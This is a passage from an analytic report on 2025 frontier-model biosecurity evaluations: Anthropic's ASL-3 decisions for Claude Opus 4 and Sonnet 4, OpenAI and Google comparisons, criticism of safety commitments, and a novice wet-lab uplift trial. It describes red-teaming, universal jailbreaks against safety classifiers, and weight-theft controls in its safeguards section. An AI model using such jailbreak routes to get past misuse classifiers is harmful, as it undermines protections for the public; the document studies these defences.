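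On LAB-Bench, Opus 4 reached or exceeded the human level on three of the four tasks and fell well short on the fourth, which involves reading scientific figures. The threshold required all four, so Opus 4 formally did not reach it. But a model probably does not need to be good at reading figures to help a novice. Anthropic also ran the tasks without search or bioinformatics tools, so the scores may understate what the model could do. Three months earlier, the company had stopped treating LAB-Bench as a valid rule-out test, and these results give little reason to reverse that decision.

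### What the specialists reported

Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days questioning each model, in both ordinary and helpful-only form. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. They found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had examined.

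The specialists still found critical errors in both models. In February, Anthropic had written that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors would have prevented real-world success. In May, it wrote that the errors of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 would have prevented it "for many actors". With that qualification, Anthropic conceded that some people might succeed despite the errors, even with Sonnet 4.

Of the differences between the two models that matched Anthropic's decisions, the clearest came from red-teaming. This evidence was not fully independent of the rest, because Deloitte, which did the red-teaming, also graded the uplift trial, wrote the knowledge questions and helped to build the long virology tasks. If its staff shared a mistaken view about which steps stop an amateur, the mistake could affect all four results and make them seem to confirm each other. The US and UK government institutes tested Opus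 4 separately before release, but Anthropic's document does not include their findings.

### Ruling out ASL-4 on thinner evidence

To release Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to establish that the model did not need ASL-4. For biological weapons, a model would need ASL-4 if it could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources, for instance to design new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was far from this threshold. The tests it relied on were newer and less developed than the ASL-3 tests, and Anthropic called its account of the ASL-4 threat preliminary.

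SecureBio's "creative biology" questions ask about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, Sonnet 4 0.37 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41. There was no human baseline yet, but SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score about 10%, so all three models probably did several times better than experts would. With model scores that high, the test couldn't rule much out. Anthropic instead compared the new models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and treated their similar scores as weak evidence that they were no more dangerous. It warned that comparing each model with the one before it can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which nobody notices that a series of small increases has crossed an important threshold.

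The British company Faculty helped develop six tasks in computational biology, each with a lower threshold for ruling the capability out and an upper one. Every model was clearly below the lower threshold on four of them. On the fifth, half of the two new models' answers were above that threshold, and on the sixth a substantial number were. Anthropic gave these high scores less weight because models could sometimes find or remember published answers without doing the analysis. That may well be right, but it means discounting high scores as evidence of danger while still accepting low scores as evidence of safety. Accepting the low scores is easier to defend, since a leaked answer can raise a score but can hardly lower one.

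One specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned several versions of the models over two days. The specialist found that Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one area but was about as capable overall as a helpful-only version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This seems to conflict with the view of the testers who called Opus 4 qualitatively different. Both views could be right if Opus 4 had become much better at guiding someone with little training but no better at helping an expert invent something new, which is roughly the distinction the two thresholds are meant to draw.

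The case for ruling out ASL-4 looks weak by the standard that Opus 4 failed to meet for ASL-3. It relied on one clean set of low scores (four tasks out of six), one comparison with an older model and one expert. It was acceptable mostly because the threshold was far away. A state programme already employs specialists, so a model must add a great deal to help it substantially, and a model that still made critical errors when helping novices was unlikely to do that. In Bayesian terms, Anthropic began with a low probability that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, and weak evidence was enough to leave it low. That reasoning can be sound, but outsiders can't check it without the starting probability, which Anthropic did not give.

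### Research and hacking

Anthropic also tested both models against its threshold for autonomous AI research. Like the virology test, one of the easier tests could not rule out the capability. It asked the models to remove near-duplicate entries from a file. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, both above the 20% threshold, so Anthropic stopped using it as a rule-out test. A set of 42 hard programming problems could still be used for that purpose. Opus 4 solved 16.6 on average and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4, both below the threshold of 21.

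A harder suite of research tasks produced low scores that are difficult to interpret. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, well below the rule-out threshold of 0.6 but also below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.440. Anthropic suspected this was partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model. If so, the scores partly reflected how well the prompts suited each model, and they understated the new models' ability. On a different suite, Opus 4 set a record by making a piece of code about 73 times faster, but it remained below the threshold on the hardest version of that task.

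Anthropic supplemented these tests with a survey of its own staff. Four employees each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own research, and none thought it could fully replace a junior researcher. The rule-out threshold required that fewer than half think so and that their median estimate of how much the model raised their productivity be below 3×. Anthropic did not report the median. Four people are a small sample, but their unanimous answer agreed with the programming results.

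Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of 39 public hacking challenges, and the company judged that neither showed catastrophic capabilities.

### Why Sonnet 4 passed and Opus 4 did not

The numerical thresholds do not explain the two decisions. Both models were below the threshold in the uplift trial and on the knowledge questions, and above it on the Virology Capabilities Test. The one result that separated them, on the first virology task, suggested that Opus 4 was dangerous, but Anthropic did not conclude that it was. A developer following the thresholds mechanically would have had to decide which test should prevail, and Anthropic had published no rule for that.

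The policy did set a general standard, which was that Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2 only if it determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the ASL-3 threshold. Most of the individual thresholds don't measure that distance, because they only sort scores into above and below. Someone has to decide how far is far enough, how much to trust each test, and what to conclude when the tests disagree. For Opus 4, Anthropic gave weight to the size of the improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to the specialists' alarm. It gave little weight to the knowledge questions, although they produced the most favourable result.

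The two decisions are arguably consistent. Middle-zone scores on the virology tasks called for additional evaluation of both models, and the uplift trial and red-teaming, which provided stronger evidence, can serve as that evaluation. For Sonnet 4, both were reassuring, with an uplift of 1.70× and specialists who saw little change from a model already in public use. For Opus 4, the uplift was close to the threshold and the specialists were worried.

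That is probably the fairest reading, but the participants in Sonnet 4's uplift trial used an earlier version of the model that was likely less capable than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic acknowledged this and planned more testing, which it did not expect to change the decision. A true uplift somewhat above 1.70× would still have been under 2.8×. But even on the most favourable reading of the ± sign, the interval for Sonnet 4 already reached 2.5×, so a modest improvement between versions could have put the released model in the same position as Opus 4.

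The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was useful because it did not require anyone to know what a score meant in the real world. If the old model was safe and the new one was about the same, the new one was safe too. But Anthropic had cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mixed evidence, including a middle-zone score on the same kind of virology task, so any remaining doubt about that model also applied to the clearance of Sonnet 4. Anthropic had identified the same frog-boiling problem in the creative biology test.

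Judgment also moved the effective thresholds in opposite directions for the two models. In the uplift trial, Anthropic held Opus 4 to something stricter than 2.8×. On the virology tasks, it compared Sonnet 4 with the 80% threshold, although the threshold for clearing a model was 50%. The stricter treatment of Opus 4 required more money and effort from the company, so it is difficult to attribute to commercial pressure. The more lenient treatment of Sonnet 4 deserves more scrutiny, even if the conclusion was right, because it let Anthropic avoid applying the same safeguards to a second model.

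Anthropic did not publish the point at which an uplift ratio becomes too close to 2.8×. The two decisions place it somewhere between 1.70× and 2.53×. A model with a ratio of 2.2× would have been below the published threshold, but nobody outside the company could have predicted which safeguards it would get.

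## Mid-2025: safeguards switched on without a finding of danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3 safeguards, calling this a "precautionary and provisional action". The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) quoted the phrase the same day in a critical article, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. One reader wondered how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. Both would have the same safeguards, but Anthropic did not claim that the second model required them, and might later remove them.

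Anthropic justified the step in two ways that do not quite match. Its policy required the higher standard for any model that the company had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below the threshold, which made ASL-3 mandatory for Opus 4. But in its announcement, Anthropic presented the step as voluntary, because the policy allows the company to use a higher standard when it is unsure whether a model needs one.

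The order of events explains most of the mismatch. Anthropic chose ASL-3 for its next most advanced model before it had that model's test results, so the decision was voluntary at first. Once the tests failed to clear Opus 4, the policy no longer allowed ASL-2.

In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic said it prepared them early because it wanted them ready before a model needed them and expected the first version to have faults. Its policy was a further reason, because it imposed restrictions if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic could use stopgaps, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for some subjects, provided they gave the same level of assurance. If the stopgaps were inadequate, it had to withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It also had to pause the training of any equally capable model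 until its security met the standard. Anthropic expected to need these restrictions rarely, but it had good reason to build the safeguards first because it might soon be unable to show that its best model did not need them.

Anthropic continued to evaluate Opus 4 after the release. If it concluded that the model had not passed the CBRN threshold, it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections. The policy sets a stricter condition for returning to ASL-2, which requires the model to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Under either standard, Anthropic would need evidence that the model lacked the capability, and Opus 4 had already scored too high on several of the tests that could have provided it. The announcement set no deadline, and without better tests the provisional decision was likely to last.

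### What Anthropic switched on

Anthropic's safeguards against misuse focus on stopping the model from helping with extended weapons workflows, because its biosecurity advisers thought that AI would help an attacker mainly with long processes that require repeated conversations. The safeguards do not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

To get that much help from a model trained to refuse, an attacker would usually need a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its restrictions. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many dangerous questions. Its red-teaming suggested that experts need considerable effort to find one, and that some jailbreaks make the model's answers so much worse that an attacker would gain little.

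The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read the user's messages and Claude's answers and can block an answer in real time. Anthropic sorted possible uses into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and ones that might be legitimate but are also relevant to weapons. It then generated artificial examples of all three and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats.

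Slower monitoring systems look for harmful exchanges that the classifiers missed. They are more accurate because they can use more time and computing power, but they cannot stop an answer that a user has already received. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers to report universal jailbreaks, and works with firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Before the launch, it ran a version of the bounty with the new classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That and other red-teaming revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it found remedies for them.

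When a new jailbreak is found, Anthropic can have a model generate many variations of it and train a classifier on them, with the aim of closing the gap within days or weeks. In its research, this method greatly reduced the success of attacks that resembled the original and helped less against unfamiliar ones. Once Anthropic has vetted them, organisations with a legitimate need, such as some biology researchers, can apply for exemptions from certain classifiers.

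To protect the weights from theft, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, many of them standard practice at security-conscious companies. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Company computers run only approved software. Anthropic had estimated in its policy that this level of security would take 5–10% of staff, and it reported 5.2%.

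The least conventional control limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights form a very large file, a slow connection gives Anthropic much longer to notice a theft. To illustrate with invented figures, copying a one-terabyte file would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and hoped eventually to set them so low that nobody could copy the weights undetected, even after breaking into its systems.

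Anthropic described the extra computing the safeguards required as "moderate" but gave no figure. It acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions and expected this to affect a narrow range of traffic, but it gave no rate. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues had reported that a research version of the classifiers required 23.7% more computing and increased the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. The version guarding Opus 4 may have performed better or worse. Anthropic also did not estimate how much harm the safeguards would prevent, which matters as much as their drawbacks in deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile.

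### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple expected-cost rule captures the case for acting before the evidence is in. Anthropic's policy contains no such formula, but the company's decision fits it. A developer should activate a safeguard when

p × L × r > C

Here p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L is the expected loss if it has and the developer does nothing, r is the share of that loss the safeguard would prevent, and C is the loss the safeguard itself causes, including from the legitimate questions it blocks. The left side is the expected loss the safeguard would prevent.

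With invented values of L = 100, r = 0.8 and C = 1, the developer breaks even when p = 1 / (100 × 0.8), or 1.25%. It should therefore activate the safeguard even if it thinks there is a 95% chance that the model is harmless. It would need to be almost 99% sure to justify leaving the safeguard off.

The rule also shows when a test can affect the decision. In the earlier worked example, before the test saturated, a fail left a 0.6% probability of danger, low enough to leave the safeguard off. After it saturated, the probability was about 10.5% after a pass and 5% after a fail. Both are far above the 1.25% threshold, so the developer should activate the safeguard whatever the result. Saturation doesn't prevent a decision here, because the developer would make the same one without the test.

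Disagreement about the model also matters less when a safeguard has few drawbacks. Someone who puts the probability of danger at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should both support activating the classifiers, which can run for months while the two continue to debate the model's risk.

Halting development is different because it entails a much larger loss than adding safeguards. Suppose a halt causes a loss of 50 and prevents the entire loss of 100. Compared with doing nothing, it is worthwhile only if p is above 50%, so the person at 60% should support it and the person at 10% should oppose it. A pass on the saturated test would move their estimates by about one percentage point at most, so the test is nearly useless for deciding whether to halt, and it was unnecessary for deciding whether to add safeguards.

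In practice, a developer would compare a halt with releasing the model under safeguards. If the safeguards prevent 80% of the loss at a cost of 1, a halt would save at most a further 20 at an extra cost of 49, so it could never be worthwhile with these numbers. But if the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 100, a halt becomes worthwhile once p exceeds about 25%. If the loss stays at 100 but the safeguards prevent only 20% of it, the break-even is about 61%. The answer therefore depends on the size of a catastrophe and the strength of the safeguards, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

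Developers do not publish the numbers that outsiders would need to check such a calculation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

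The rule can also be applied to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic left at ASL-2. Developing the classifiers was mostly a one-off expense. Extending them to a second model would mainly add computing costs and mistaken refusals, so C should be lower for that model. If C fell from 1 to 0.2 in the example, the break-even probability would fall to 0.25%. A favourable reading of Sonnet 4's uplift trial gives about a 0.5% chance that its true uplift was above Anthropic's threshold, twice the break-even figure. A developer reasoning this way would therefore need very strong evidence to leave safeguards it had already built off a model nearly as capable. The example can't settle whether Sonnet 4 should have had them, because its values are invented and the uplift ratio is only a proxy for danger. Anthropic did not explain why the added expense and refusals outweighed the remaining doubt.

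### OpenAI and Google

In a June 2025 post on biology, OpenAI predicted that its upcoming models would reach the High level of its Preparedness Framework, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did not claim that any existing model had reached that level. OpenAI was already preparing safeguards, including training models to refuse, monitoring their use and testing the defences with outside experts. It argued that waiting for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough would be unacceptable.

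On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards. Like Anthropic, it did so without claiming a finding of danger. It said it was taking a precautionary approach and had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

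OpenAI's wording is less informative than Anthropic's. By saying it "could not rule out" a capability, Anthropic admitted that its case for safety had failed. OpenAI said only that it lacked definitive evidence of danger, which is true of nearly every model, including o1-preview, which OpenAI had cleared the previous September. That explains why OpenAI stopped short of a finding, but not what had changed. In April, OpenAI had released o3 without treating it as High, although o3 had outscored most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI might reply that an agent able to use tools is more helpful to a novice than a model that mainly answers questions. But the change could also reflect a different judgment about similar evidence.

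At OpenAI, that judgment starts with a Safety Advisory Group, which assesses a model's capability level and recommends what to do. Stelling and colleagues note that the company's leaders can also decide without the group, and that the board can reverse a decision.

Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels, which resemble Anthropic's thresholds, and sets an alert threshold below each one. A model that crosses the alert threshold might reach the full level before the next round of testing, so Google examines it more closely and draws up a response. Google's June 2025 documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had not reached the first CBRN level. In August, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, reported that the model had enough technical knowledge in some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold.

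An early warning describes a test score, and Google did not claim that Deep Think had reached the critical level. Its position was close to those of Anthropic and OpenAI because its usual evidence no longer left a comfortable margin. The separate alert threshold lets outsiders see that the margin is shrinking before the company has to decide whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic's policy had no published equivalent for biology.

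An alert commits Google to less, however. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google does not commit to publishing its test results, and it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses a material risk to public safety. An alert alone would not meet that condition. Anthropic had committed to notify a relevant authority whenever a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and a precautionary activation can meet that condition.

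### The dispute over earlier commitments

In the article, Lovely accused Anthropic of dropping a promise when the time came to keep it. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, the company had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". When it released Opus 4, the company still had not set out the ASL-4 safeguards in its policy, and said there only that a future update would add more information about them.

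An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. This is a good reply to the broadest version of the charge, because Anthropic had added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes in March 2025 and tested Opus 4 against it before release. At least one critic who had repeated the charge withdrew it after someone at Anthropic pointed this out.

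The reply does not cover everything in the original promise. Lovely noted that in 2023 Anthropic had also promised to have "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching the next level, before it trained ASL-3 models. The 2025 policy has no detailed equivalent. It also gives Anthropic longer to decide on safeguards. Anthropic now promises to describe the safeguards for a threshold before it trains or deploys a model that reaches it, whereas the 2023 promise required it to define them one level earlier.

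That delay matters especially for precaution. Anthropic could apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4 without proof of danger because it had already developed them. If it could not rule out that a later model needed ASL-4 safeguards, and none existed, it would have to improvise or hold the model back, and uncertain evidence does little to guide such an expensive decision.

Whether Anthropic broke the 2023 promise also depends on what it means to "reach" ASL-3. A reader of Lovely's article suggested that the company might not have broken it, because it had never determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. If so, a company could keep such a commitment from taking effect for as long as it acted on precaution rather than on a finding. The more natural reading is that the promise was meant to keep planning one step ahead of the models, and so applied to a model that Anthropic could not clear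 for ASL-2.

A second accusation, which Lovely later called the more significant of the two, concerned security. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the list of people its ASL-3 security had to stop. According to its version history, Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

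Critics doubted that it was minor. Many technical employees might be able to request such access, and Anthropic did not publish how many. The definition also leaves unclear whether "insiders" include staff at the cloud companies whose data centres hold the weights. Outside hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that does not try to stop a dishonest employee may also be easier for a criminal gang to steal from. Anthropic's two-person approval system reduces this danger, because one stolen account is less likely to give access to the weights.

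Anthropic argued that theft of the model's weights contributed little to the risk the ASL-3 threshold was meant to address. In support of this, a novice who wants help with a biological weapon is unlikely to get it by recruiting a trusted insider at an AI company. Critics answered that someone else might steal the weights for commercial reasons, and that the model could then spread widely without classifiers. This worry is reasonable but depends on a longer chain of events.

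The timing led some critics to suspect that Anthropic had lowered the requirement because it could not meet the old one. There is no public evidence that the company was in breach. It might have relied on temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep, or it might have concluded that the old wording required more than the company had intended. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, because the company both wrote the standard and judged its own compliance. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to hold it accountable.

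The charge that Anthropic acted "quietly" is weaker than the charge that it relaxed its commitments. Anthropic recorded the insider change in its public version history and published a redline, a copy of the policy with every change marked. Lovely amended his article to acknowledge that a redline on the site discussed the ASL-4 change, though the main page did not highlight it.

Anthropic compares well with other developers on this point. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety policies and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The exact percentages deserve some caution because one of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and no human other than Zhu independently checked the results. Zhu found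 that only Anthropic published redlines, beginning with the May 2025 revision. But redlines show changes in wording, not their importance, so readers still had to decide whether the insider exclusion was minor.

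## June 2025 to February 2026: do the biology tests measure the risk?

Anthropic could not use its biology tests to rule out dangerous capabilities in Claude Opus 4, but OpenAI had released o3 without High safeguards after similarly high scores. Both uses of the tests drew criticism in June 2025. Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, asked whether high scores were good evidence that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, asked how developers could conclude from such scores that a model was safe. More tests of the same kind could not answer either question, but an experiment that began that month in a Massachusetts laboratory had a better chance of doing so.

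### What the question sets leave out

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight developers had published about their biological testing. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they did any. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

The developers used three public question sets most often. Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative than the other two because it targets practical knowledge of work with viruses. LAB-Bench covers general biology and draws on published information. Ho and Berg doubted that the errors planted in its ProtocolQA procedures resemble real ones, and they pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) asks textbook-style questions about hazardous topics. Its makers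 intended it for research on making models forget such knowledge, which may be why it measures laboratory ability poorly.

Ho and Berg thought even a high VCT score was ambiguous, as Righetti had thought of such scores in 2024. Sceptics of the risk had raised two obstacles that the developers' tests barely measured. One is somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't easily put into words. The other is equipment, since virologists say that making a synthetic virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Anthropic's uplift trial relied on written plans, so it did not measure physical skill and covered access to equipment only marginally, if at all.

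Ho and Berg accepted both objections but did not think they settled the matter. Expert virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and quite a few people already have access to a laboratory. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could help amateurs make bioweapons, but that the danger was plausible enough for Anthropic to be "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These two judgments are consistent only because Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was safe. If the policy had required evidence of danger before acting, the same review would have supported leaving the safeguards off.

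### No stated bar for o3

Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, was more concerned with what developers concluded from the scores. OpenAI had reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. Yet OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, an ability that would have made them High. OpenAI did not state what score would have made o3 High, or why these scores were not quite enough.

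Stein-Perlman thought the results seemed to suggest that o3 did have dangerous capabilities and certainly did not rule them out. The first claim is too strong, but the second is hard to dispute, because o3 did not clearly fail any of the four tests. OpenAI could have repeated the argument about hands-on skills that it made for o1-preview. But if that was the real reason for releasing o3, the scores had little to do with the decision.

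Google DeepMind disclosed even less. It wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" and mentioned open-ended red-teaming, but the only results it shared were scores on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

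Anthropic published more thresholds than either, but Stein-Perlman called those for the uplift trial and the bioweapons knowledge questions absurd. He also objected that Sonnet 4 could be less capable than Opus 4 and still have a dangerous capability. A threshold is also hard to interpret unless the developer says how it counts attempts. When Google DeepMind rescored a test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, the model's score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

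The three companies do not seem to have replied publicly to the post. One commenter defended high thresholds, arguing that a good score shows little because the tests do not require the long-term memory or continual learning that much real work does. The commenter could not see why, on that view, Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe.

Both criticisms come back to the same unknown, which is how far answering questions about laboratory work is from doing it.

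### A trial in a real laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site tried to measure that distance directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public randomized trial of its kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The participants worked for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

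Participants could use the models whose safety was in dispute (Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, o3 and the Gemini 2.5 series), all with safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Righetti was one of the trial's authors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, provided part of the funding and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

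Together, the five tasks used harmless materials to imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

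| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval where given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated post hoc | n/a | n/a | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome, though the difference was well within chance. It did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest gain was in cell culture, where the difference was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among regular attenders (P = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group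 with models completed each step except the last step of the DNA task.

So few people finished that the researchers added an analysis they had not planned. They pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. (The interval for the main outcome has the same upper limit but comes from a different calculation.) An analysis chosen after the first results are in deserves less weight than a registered one, but the step-by-step results point the same way.

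The participants' accounts suggest some reasons for the small effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Two in five people with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

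### What nine successes can exclude

Only nine people in the trial achieved the main outcome. With three more successes in the group with models, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. The result is therefore poor evidence that the models made no difference, and it provides practically no evidence that they hindered participants.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the much lower rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial therefore cannot rule out a doubling. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 17%.

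The study can rule out the idea that AI had made this work easy for novices. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without models and 27% with them, and the virologists' median was 30% and 40%. If the true rate with models had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 participants who had them should have succeeded, but only four did. A standard interval around that 5.2% success rate runs from about 2% to 13%.

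What the trial says about danger depends on how much uplift counts as dangerous. Suppose someone began with a 10% probability that the models produced the 5× uplift that Anthropic associated with significant added risk, and a 90% probability that they had no effect. With each possibility fitted to the data as well as it can be, the main result is about 39 times as likely if the models had no effect. If the worry is an uplift of only 2×, the result is about 2.6 times as likely:

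Worry about 5×: odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 350, or 0.3%

Worry about 2×: odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 23, or 4%

The break-even probability in the earlier example with invented costs was 1.25%. After the trial, someone worried about a fivefold effect would put its probability well below that figure, while someone worried about a doubling would still be well above it. Anthropic's other threshold, 2.8×, is just above the top of the trial's interval, but the two are not directly comparable because the threshold is a ratio of marks for written plans and the trial's result is a ratio of people who finished a laboratory task.

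### Was the precaution unnecessary?

The trial is the best public evidence that the models of mid-2025 had not crossed the novice threshold by a wide margin. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released Opus 4 in May 2025. The trial began a month later, and its results came out nine months after the release. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and all the materials, so the trial could not measure any help the models might give with acquiring them, the stage of an attack that Anthropic's own trial had studied.

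The 65 original forecasters who answered again after seeing the results changed their estimates only a little. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 (one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage), 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked how a fivefold uplift in a future trial would change these estimates, and the median answer was 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that such trials were relevant but that much besides laboratory skill determines whether an outbreak happens.

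METR (2026) published reflections by one of the trial's authors, who still favours precaution, partly because safeguards take months to build. Running safeguards early also gives the developer time to reduce mistaken refusals. The same author cautions that a trial may underestimate a model's real capability, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. The result is therefore a poor upper bound on capability, as is the result of an ordinary test with weak elicitation.

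### Planning and laboratory work

Similar models helped novices far more with computer-based problems than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without biology training eight sets of these problems, including the VCT and LAB-Bench, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The study was small, with one group of ten people and another of 47, and it measured accuracy on problems rather than completion of a task. Still, the low end of its interval is just above the high end of the interval from the laboratory study.

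Government testing had already pointed to a large effect on written work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus. It also reported that novices with model help could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which fits less well with the null result. Los Alamos National Laboratory, OpenAI's partner in the unfinished laboratory test of 2024, ran a pilot with its own inexperienced staff. The pilot's report, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), starts from the view that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge.

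A later analysis of the Active Site data complicates the conclusion that models help with thinking and that manual skill is the bottleneck. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), part of a team from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before assembling them. That choice requires only analysis, so a model with enough information should be able to make it.

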